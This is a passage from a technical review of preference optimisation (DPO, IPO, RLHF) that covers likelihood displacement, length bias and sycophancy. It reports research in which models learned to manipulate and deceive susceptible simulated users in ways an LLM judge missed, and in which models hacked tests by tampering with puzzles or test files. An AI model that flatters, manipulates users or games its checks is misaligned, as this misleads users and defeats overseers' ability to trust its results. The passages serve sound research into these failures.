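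Probabilities add up to one, so if the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. In the three-summary example, the rejected summary A started at 60%, the chosen summary B at 10% and the unrated summary C at 30%. If B's log-probability falls by 2 nats and A's by 12, B ends up at 1.4%, A at almost zero and C at 98.6%. A policy that gives B 70% and leaves C at 30% has the same loss.

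Lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also be the quickest way to widen the margin. If the chosen answer has a probability of 20% and the rejected one 2%, lowering the rejected answer to 1% widens the gap in log-probability by 0.69, while raising the chosen answer to 21% widens it by only 0.05. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis by Feng and colleagues (2024), which found that DPO tends to prioritise lowering the rejected answer and depends strongly on the supervised starting point. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the model's weights, so this arithmetic indicates only a tendency.

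Making a single real summary less likely frees very little probability for other answers. A particular 40-token summary might start with a probability of e^(−60), and reducing that to zero would make no practical difference. The effect becomes large because an update that makes one summary less likely also changes the probabilities of a great many similar ones.

### Many policies fit the same labels

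Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the loss has a minimum, infinitely many policies reach it while giving probability to unrated answers, provided two conditions hold. First, it must be possible to change the log-probabilities of the rated answers, lowering at least one, without changing any margin in the data. Second, every prompt must have at least one possible answer outside the data. The proof takes a policy that minimises the loss, lowers the probabilities of rated answers in the way the first condition allows, and gives the freed probability to unrated answers.

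Both conditions are easy to meet. Lowering the log-probability of every rated answer to a prompt by the same amount leaves the margins between them unchanged, and no dataset contains every answer that a language model could write.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. One label prefers y1 to y2, another prefers y2 to y1, and nobody rates y3. If the reference policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the DPO loss, however much probability it gives y3. A policy that splits its answers evenly between y1 and y2 (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore fits the labels as well as one that always gives the unrated y3 (0, 0, 1). Strictly, the second policy is a limit, because the ratio of y1 to y2 is undefined when both probabilities are zero.

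The example proves that a bad solution exists, but training might never reach it. If the model stores a separate logit for each answer and starts at the reference policy, the gradients from the two labels cancel and DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Something else has to push probability towards y3, and the shared weights in a neural network can do this.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that moves through a tree by choosing one of three actions at each step. Each action stands for a token, and a sequence of actions stands for an answer. They fine-tuned the network on three demonstration sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

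All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the preference data, and it tended to collect on a few of them. The rated sequences often became much less likely, though in some DPO plots the chosen sequence kept a large share. DPO's results were also noisy, and repeating the experiment with the same β divided the probability differently, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. The researchers deliberately used a single preference to exaggerate the shortage of data. The experiment shows that ordinary training can reach these solutions, but not how often it does so in a language model trained on thousands of pairs.

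They also suggest why a small β might make the problem worse. One can read a DPO-trained policy as estimating the value of each partial answer from the values of all possible next tokens, including tokens that never followed that text in the data. With a small β, this estimate is close to the highest of those values, so a single overrated token can raise the estimated value of every partial answer that leads to it. They did not test this interpretation separately.

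IPO's fixed target doesn't remove the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that if the data never include a third answer, y3, any policy with the right ratio between y1 and y2 minimises the IPO loss. If that ratio is 3 to 1, probabilities of (75%, 25%, 0%) and (3%, 1%, 96%) for y1, y2 and y3 both minimise it. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution requires the data to cover every answer the policy may give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that data almost never supply enough constraints to guarantee a unique solution, so IPO also fails to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

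### Labels that never conflict

The conflicting labels in the three-answer example at least give the DPO loss a finite minimum. Most preference datasets have only one label for each pair, and the loss then has no finite minimum.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a case where everyone prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model then has to give y a 100% chance of winning, which requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. Dividing that gap by β leaves it infinite, so the formula for the best policy gives y′ a probability of zero, however large β is.

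Small samples can produce the same result even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent labellers all choose it 51% of the time, which makes the data look unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) similarly concludes that, for a single pair, DPO drives the rejected answer's probability to zero. This happens partly because the chosen answer competes with the rejected one for probability and partly because the loss penalises any probability the rejected answer still has.

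Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with three possible answers, one label for each pair, and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave essentially all the probability to the top answer at every β they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was large. With two answers that start out equally likely, the IPO loss described earlier gives the preferred answer a probability of σ(1/β). That is 73% with β = 1 and 52% with β = 10, whereas DPO's solution gives it 100% in both cases.

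In another simulation, DPO eliminated an answer that had never won a comparison. The researchers expect this to be much more common in real data, because a small dataset includes many answers only once.

RLHF's reward model is trained with the same loss, so fitting the data perfectly can also require an infinite gap between scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from becoming extreme. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses this protection. The explanation is plausible, but their simulations compared DPO with IPO and did not test it on RLHF.

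In practice, β still matters, because training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. The DPO loss is close to zero at a margin of 3. Reaching that margin with β = 0.1 requires shifting the log-odds by 30 nats, which multiplies the odds by about ten trillion, whereas β = 1 requires a shift of only 3 nats, which multiplies them by about 20. In the single-pass Pythia runs, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β. The theoretical result describes where DPO would end up after unlimited training on labels that never conflict.

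### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers the loss while making the chosen answers less probable on average. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before DPO and at its lowest during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

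| Model | Trained to prefer | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
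| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor guide to the harm. Llama's "Yes" almost vanished, but its probability went to versions of the same word with different capitalisation or an extra space. The meaning reversed only when the chosen and rejected words were already similar. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, and with base models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

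#### Why "Yes" can gain from "No over Never"

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. It also stores a list of numbers for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. This raises the logit of any token whose list points that way.

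Suppose the lists are (2, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never", where the first number roughly represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), a step towards agreement. Adding this to the hidden embedding raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If the three words started with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, they end up at 71%, 28% and 1%. "No" was 8 times as probable as "Never" and is now 22 times as probable, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually outputs "Yes".

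These numbers are invented and leave out part of the update. Training also adjusts the lists for the tokens, which pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is more severe when the lists for the chosen and rejected tokens are more alike, and when other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference. They also prove that the chosen token can't become less likely if the hidden embedding stays fixed. This counts against an earlier hypothesis by Ren and Sutherland (2024) that pushing down the rejected token squeezes probability towards tokens that are already likely. With a fixed embedding, the upward push on the chosen token cancels that effect.

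#### Longer answers

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each position in the text also matter. Let H be the sum of these embeddings over an answer. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), as

CHES = ⟨H_chosen, H_rejected⟩ − ‖H_chosen‖²

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test it, they took sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score from a public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and ran DPO on each set separately. The higher the score, the further the chosen answers' probability fell. On the pairs with the lowest scores, it rose.

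Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had earlier attributed displacement to pairs that differ by only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one digit. Razin and colleagues describe their evidence as coming from controlled settings. The formula for the loss partly supports the explanation based on token differences. If two answers share an opening, its probability appears in both terms of the margin and cancels, so the loss does nothing to keep it likely. But in the UltraFeedback test, the CHES score identified the pairs that caused displacement and the number of differing tokens did not. Two answers can be worded quite differently and still have similar hidden embeddings.

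Later papers propose further causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probability of answers with related meanings, so an update for one prompt can undo an update for another. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward not being normalised over unseen answers. Both accounts are compatible with the embedding explanation, because all three involve changes to answers outside the training pair.

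#### Training a model to refuse made it comply

Displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one.

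Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO then trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" over "Never". On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The models began to comply with requests they used to refuse, although compliance was never labelled as better than refusal.

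Two further tests support the explanation. The refusal rate no longer dropped when the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar embeddings, as measured by a length-adjusted version of the score. It did drop when they trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two compliant answers. All the answers came from the model being trained, so using a model's own answers is not enough to prevent displacement.

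The experiment used only two fairly small models and a dataset of only unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues say that catastrophic displacement doesn't always happen, and point to the many models that DPO has improved. Their theory also describes the direction of change at a single moment, not over the whole course of training.

### Is a falling probability a bad sign?

Some researchers regard falling probabilities for the chosen answers as normal. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument from an earlier paper by four of them. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers before they start DPO. If this has worked well, the chosen answers look like typical answers from the reference policy, and averaging over one is almost the same as averaging over the other:

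E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], over chosen answers ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average on the left therefore starts at zero, when the two policies are identical, and any change to the policy lowers it. On this view, the chosen answers become less likely simply because the policy changes, which it must do to improve.

The Pythia win rates at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, so Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in the probability of those answers is necessary for improvement under the usual pipeline.

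The argument depends on the chosen answers being typical of the reference policy, but they often aren't. When a labeller picks the better of two answers from that policy, the chosen answers are better than average. A policy that exactly matched the distribution of chosen answers would *raise* their log-probability by 0.19 nats on average, by the best-of-n formula with n = 2. A small β can still lower the average by concentrating the policy on a few excellent answers, but the fall is no longer inevitable. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole cause either, because Razin and colleagues saw displacement in models trained without it.

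The two groups agree that the chosen answers' probability often falls, and much of their disagreement comes from the tasks they studied. A Reddit post can be summarised well in a huge number of ways, so a model can abandon the summaries in the dataset and write others that are just as good. An unsafe request allows far fewer kinds of acceptable answer, and a maths problem usually has one correct result. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on maths and reasoning, and notes that displacement is more likely to be harmful where only a few answers are correct. A developer therefore needs to know which answers gained probability, and the average for the chosen answers doesn't show this. Several newer losses, including those in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), are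 designed to stop the chosen answers' probability from falling.

### How this differs from fooling a reward model

In RLHF, a bad unfamiliar answer gains probability because the reward model overrates it. In DPO, an unrated answer gains probability as a side effect of updates to other answers. The loss includes no score for the unrated answer, and the answer's implicit reward rises only because its probability has risen.

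The refusal experiment is a clear case of over-optimisation, because the loss improved while the behaviour that the training was meant to encourage became rarer. It doesn't fit the usual idea of reward hacking well. The labels consistently ranked refusals above compliance, so the model wasn't exploiting labellers who liked harmful answers.

In the three-answer example, a reward model's score for y3 would also be a guess. If the model happens to score y3 one point above the other two answers, the best RLHF policy with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy gives y3 a probability of 99.99%. Replacing DPO with a reward model would not have protected the policy from that mistake.

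But RLHF gives developers a better chance of catching it. The policy has to generate y3 during training to get the inflated score, so someone can read the answer, label it and correct the reward model. DPO training never generates an answer, so developers can't see the problem until they sample from a checkpoint.

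## Which faults in human feedback survive the change of method?

A policy can go wrong because it has to extrapolate to answers that nobody rated, or because people rated the answers badly. More varied data reduces the extrapolation, and a different algorithm may extrapolate differently. But if raters favour long or flattering answers, a policy that fits their labels perfectly will favour them too, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of method still matters, because some methods amplify a bias instead of only copying it.

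### A slight preference for longer answers

A model might have two equally good answers to each prompt, one long and one short, and give each half the time. If raters comparing the two pick the long one 60% of the time, a model fine-tuned on the chosen answers will also write the long one 60% of the time, so it copies the raters' bias toward length.

The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the same choices by scoring the long answer log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41 points, above the short one. At the optimum that RLHF and DPO share, the odds of a long answer against a short one are

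exp(log 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of a long answer are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so 98% of the answers are long. Both methods have fitted the labels correctly. The objective gives long answers a slightly higher reward, and with a small β that difference is enough to make the model produce them almost every time.

The KL penalty does little to prevent a shift toward long answers. Going from 50% to 98% long answers moves the policy only 0.61 nats, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.06 points of reward, while the gain is about 0.20.

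Imitation also amplifies the bias toward long answers if a reward model chooses which answers to imitate. Labelers prefer the long answer 60% of the time, but a reward model trained on their labels scores it higher every time. Best-of-4 therefore keeps a short answer only when all four samples are short, which happens one time in 16 if half of all samples are short.

| Training | Share of long answers |
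|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% |
| Imitating the raters' choices | 60% |
| Imitating the reward model's best of 4 | 94% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | 60% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | 69% |
| RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 98% |

Repeated rounds of imitation can also lead to the same result. If raters compare two fresh samples in each round, half of the first pairs contain two answers of the same length, so one round raises the share of long answers to only 55%. But each round starts from the share the previous one reached, and after ten rounds 89% of answers are long.

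More labels from the same raters would only make the 60% figure more precise. They would help with errors from extrapolating to answers raters haven't seen, but here the raters have seen both answers.

### Length under reinforcement learning

Real preference data has a bias of about this size. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum determined the preferred answer; and RLCD, where a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on each. In an appendix, they also trained with DPO. Lengths in the table are averages, in tokens.

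| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Length before preference training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement disappeared. PPO had raised the reward by moving to longer answers, which the reward model already scored higher. The Stack figure probably understates the effect of length, because the answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO.

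DPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets, though less than PPO did. This is some evidence in DPO's favour, but it doesn't establish that DPO is less prone to lengthening answers, because a different β could produce a different length. DPO's implicit reward was also slightly worse than the explicit reward model at predicting preferences, with 57% accuracy against 62% on WebGPT.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

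reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward model, PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. So a reward with no information about content reproduced nearly all of the measured benefit of human feedback.

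A simple preference for long answers can't fully explain the judges' choices. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only PPO. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps PPO close to the starting model, led it to lengthen answers with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, length-only PPO did worse on WebGPT and RLCD. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

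#### How a small bias becomes a strong one

Longer answers won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking how confidently the model predicted each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed low for most pairs. The pairs it predicted confidently were mainly those where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mainly those where the shorter answer had won. Length was easy to learn, and the reward model relied on it when it couldn't learn much else.

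The effect of removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often varied by dataset. On Stack, it eliminated the correlation between length and reward, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, which the judges preferred to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing the labels can therefore fix the problem, but only if the remaining data contains something other than length for the model to learn.

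Human labels don't always reward length. A reward model trained on harmlessness judgements gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and PPO didn't make the language model's answers longer. The researchers noticed that the answers eventually began to look strange in other ways.

### Length under DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) ran the main study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model.

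The chosen answers in both datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for the summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for the conversations. DPO's answers were about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them longer still, as in the 60–40 example. But that example has only two possible lengths. The real models wrote answers longer than almost anything in the preference data, so they had also extrapolated.

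Park and colleagues studied the extrapolation by checking how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length explained little or none of the variance in reward on the dataset's answers, but between 30% and 46% on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO, like RLHF, exploits errors outside the range of its data.

Part of this correlation may come from how implicit reward is calculated, however. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answers, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the average implicit reward is β times the KL divergence. If a policy has moved away from its reference, its longer answers will therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards. The excessive length is better evidence of extrapolation than the correlation is. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the related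 argument that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and proposes a modified loss that shortened answers by 10–40% while improving performance.

#### A penalty for length

PPO's developers can deduct points for length from the reward. DPO has no separate reward, so Park and colleagues put the deduction into the RLHF objective and derived a new loss from it. The objective becomes the expected value of r(x, y) − α·|y|, minus the usual KL penalty, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is the price of each one. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this objective adds α·|y| to the formula for the reward, so the loss for a pair is

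−log σ(m + α·|y_chosen| − α·|y_rejected|)

where m is DPO's ordinary margin. If the chosen answer is longer, its length already accounts for some of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the chosen answer is shorter, the policy has more to learn.

In the 60–40 example, with a difference of 20 tokens and α = 0.02, the length penalty would remove 0.40 of the 0.41 points. With β = 0.1, the share of long answers would then be about 51% instead of 98%. But with α = 0.05, the penalty would be a full point, and 99.7% of the answers would be short. A small β amplifies errors in the penalty as much as errors in the labels, and nobody knows in advance how much of a real preference for longer answers is justified.

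With the penalty, answers stayed much closer to their original length. At the same β, GPT-4 rated the answers slightly better for conversations and slightly worse for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer between models whose answers had the same average length, where the penalty raised the win rate by almost 20% for conversations and almost 15% for summaries. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so it probably undervalued the shorter ones.

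Without the penalty, the conversation model's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while answer length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs, and the final model won more often, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Later experiments count against reading that result as evidence that length causes DPO's over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty when training Pythia 2.8B on summaries. The penalty changed the model's quality at a given KL divergence, making it worse than standard DPO when the divergence was small. With or without the penalty, the win rate fell at high divergence, and the penalty may have made the fall worse. They also found that the implicit reward depended on length most strongly in the smallest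 model, which fits the idea that a weak model relies on simple features.

Removing one easy fault may leave training to exploit others. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for faults that someone can express as a penalty. Length can be measured by counting tokens, but nobody has an equally simple way to measure flattery.

### Sycophancy in the labels

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Luo and colleagues' policy would in principle learn sycophancy whenever people praise its flattery, as in the earlier example. Anthropic researchers looked for the same incentive in real data.

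In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices correctly 71.3% of the time, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

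Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, though its exact rank varied with the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. But in the two-answer example with β = 0.1, even a 56–44 preference would produce the favoured answer 92% of the time.

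A second experiment tested whether people would recognise a false answer if it was well written. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a persuasive reply endorsing each one. They scored these replies against corrections, using the reward model from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

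Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Users who do may well be harder to convince. More ratings from similar people wouldn't fix labels like these, but better-informed raters might.

### When does optimisation increase sycophancy?

A bias in the labels doesn't guarantee that training will make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the selected answers agreed less with users' mistaken suggestions and repeated fewer of their mistakes about who wrote a poem. They were still more sycophantic than the answers the same reward model chose when the researchers added a request for truthful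 replies to its input. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation should increase sycophancy. At the optimum shared by RLHF and DPO, agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when

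E[exp(r(x, y)/β)] over agreeing answers > E[exp(r(x, y)/β)] over correcting answers

with both averages taken over answers from the reference policy. If β is large, this amounts to comparing the average reward of the two groups. If β is small, the highest-scoring answers in each group dominate the averages.

Whether agreement rises or falls can therefore depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the reference policy agrees half the time. Of its agreeing answers, 90% score 0 and the other 10% are charming and score 1. Every correction scores 0.2, so corrections score higher on average. With β = 1, agreement falls to 49%. When the developer optimises harder, with β = 0.1, agreement rises to 99.7%, nearly all of it from the charming answers.

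Shapira and colleagues derive a similar condition for best-of-n, in which large values of n give the top answers more weight. If a model already corrects the user almost always, either method has little agreement to amplify. But these results assume perfect optimisation, which real DPO runs don't achieve.

### Sycophancy after DPO

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in the open model OLMo-3-7B before and after DPO. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers using 11 different messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. A later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers left the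 rate about the same.

No human rater had rewarded this behaviour. For about half of the preference pairs, OLMo 3's developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, because they assumed the larger model would usually write the better answer. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a challenge. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs.

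Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the smaller model's answers became the chosen ones. DPO gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed labels, which was well below the rate before training. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

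They also compared different losses on the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. KTO, IPO, SimPO and three other preference methods all increased it at least as much as DPO. This is much like the 60–40 example, where imitation reproduces a tendency and preference optimisation amplifies it. The comparison isn't exact, because the bias here was a difference between two teachers, not how often people made a particular choice.

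The fault would also have been very hard to find by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with several turns. Just 11 included a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving up a right answer. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect. The fault seems to have been spread thinly across ordinary-looking answers.

#### DPO can also reduce it

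Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. After each model answered a question, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." In the OLMo-2 family, models abandoned correct answers more often after each stage, including DPO. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most likely to give in after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO made it less likely to do so.

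Blank and colleagues also found that sycophancy fell slightly after DPO in Tülu 3. When they replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the data.

Ordinary supervised training can introduce the fault too. Yao and colleagues found that the base models they could test, which had learned only to predict text, mostly kept their answers when challenged, while every model with further training gave in more often. The base models already showed a different form of sycophancy. They shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and shifted further when that person was a professor rather than an unreliable stranger.

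Their measurements also show why a model can change its answers less often even when users influence it more. If a model favours the right answer by 1 nat and a user's claim moves it 2 nats towards the wrong one, the answer changes. After training, the model might favour the right answer by 5 nats and the same claim might move it 3 nats. The answer would then stay the same, although the claim had a larger effect. Yao and colleagues found that post-training generally made models much firmer in their answers, whether right or wrong.

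These studies used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions. Yao and colleagues examined only the first letter of each answer, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before replying.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Users' own ratings offer a more direct incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if developers trained on them. Language models played the users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The model in training talked to these simulated users, who rated the conversations, and KTO updated the model on the ratings. The cycle then repeated with the updated model.

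The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

The formula for the best policy suggests why a small minority of susceptible users is enough. It applies separately to each prompt, so if a conversation reveals that a user is susceptible, the other 98% of users don't affect the best reply. They only make examples of manipulation rarer in training and harder for developers to notice. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

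Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One mixed ordinary safety training into the process, and the other used a language model as a judge to filter out harmful conversations before training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leaving the model with subtler forms of manipulation. Manipulation that the judge misses can still get good ratings and stay in the training data.

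KTO can learn from a fixed set of rated answers, but here the training data kept changing. In each round the model could try new replies, and training reinforced the ones that users rated highly. Williams and colleagues describe this process as reinforcement learning. A single pass of KTO over old conversations could still teach manipulation if those conversations contained it, but the model couldn't try new tactics and learn from the ratings. The users were also simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real people would reward manipulation.

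## Can supervised training itself teach a model to hack?

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model learns from the answers that pass a filter. A hack that passes the filter enters the training set as a successful answer, and the supervised loss treats it like any other. A single pass of training on such data may hardly change the model's behavior. In the most carefully controlled experiment on this question, hacking emerged only when reinforcement learning followed.

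### How hacks get through a filter

Suppose a model hacks the test on 1% of its attempts at a programming problem, and half of its honest attempts are correct. Out of every 100 attempts, the filter keeps one hack and about 50 honest solutions, so hacks make up about 2% of the training examples for that problem. On a harder problem, where only one honest attempt in 20 is correct, the filter keeps one hack and about five honest solutions, so hacks make up about 17%. The share of hacks is therefore highest on the problems that the model solves honestly least often.

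Repeating the process can make hacking spread. A hack that works on one problem often works on all of them, whereas an honest approach succeeds only some of the time. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt passes, and suppose that the hack always passes and that each round of training reproduces the mix of approaches in the filtered data. Each round then multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest attempts by 1/q. If 1% of attempts are hacks at the start and q = 0.5, the ratio doubles every round, and after seven rounds 56% of attempts are hacks. If training also makes the model better at the task and q rises to 0.9, the ratio grows by only 11% per round. The wrong-language translations that He and colleagues found under repeated imitation spread in a similar way.

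The filter's own records can't show which of the accepted answers were hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues this for reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and the argument applies equally to a filter for supervised training. Training uses only the verdicts, so the complete record of a run (every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient) would be the same if a different subset of the accepted answers had been correct. Finding the hacks requires outside information, such as a second check or a person who reads the answers.

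### A puzzle that a model can solve or fake

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could count hacks exactly. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them, using each one once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. One file contains the puzzle and another the test, and the model returns edited copies of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, but also by altering it or tampering with the test. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could always check whether the model had solved it.

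The researchers collected about 16,000 worked answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to hack, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 190 of the answers they kept (about 1.2%) were hacks.

The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using new puzzles, the GRPO algorithm and a reward for passing the test. They then restarted the models that had not learned to hack, with five passes of supervised fine-tuning on the filtered answers before the same reinforcement learning.

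Without the supervised stage, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have used the same loophole. The table shows what happened to five of those six when the supervised stage came first.

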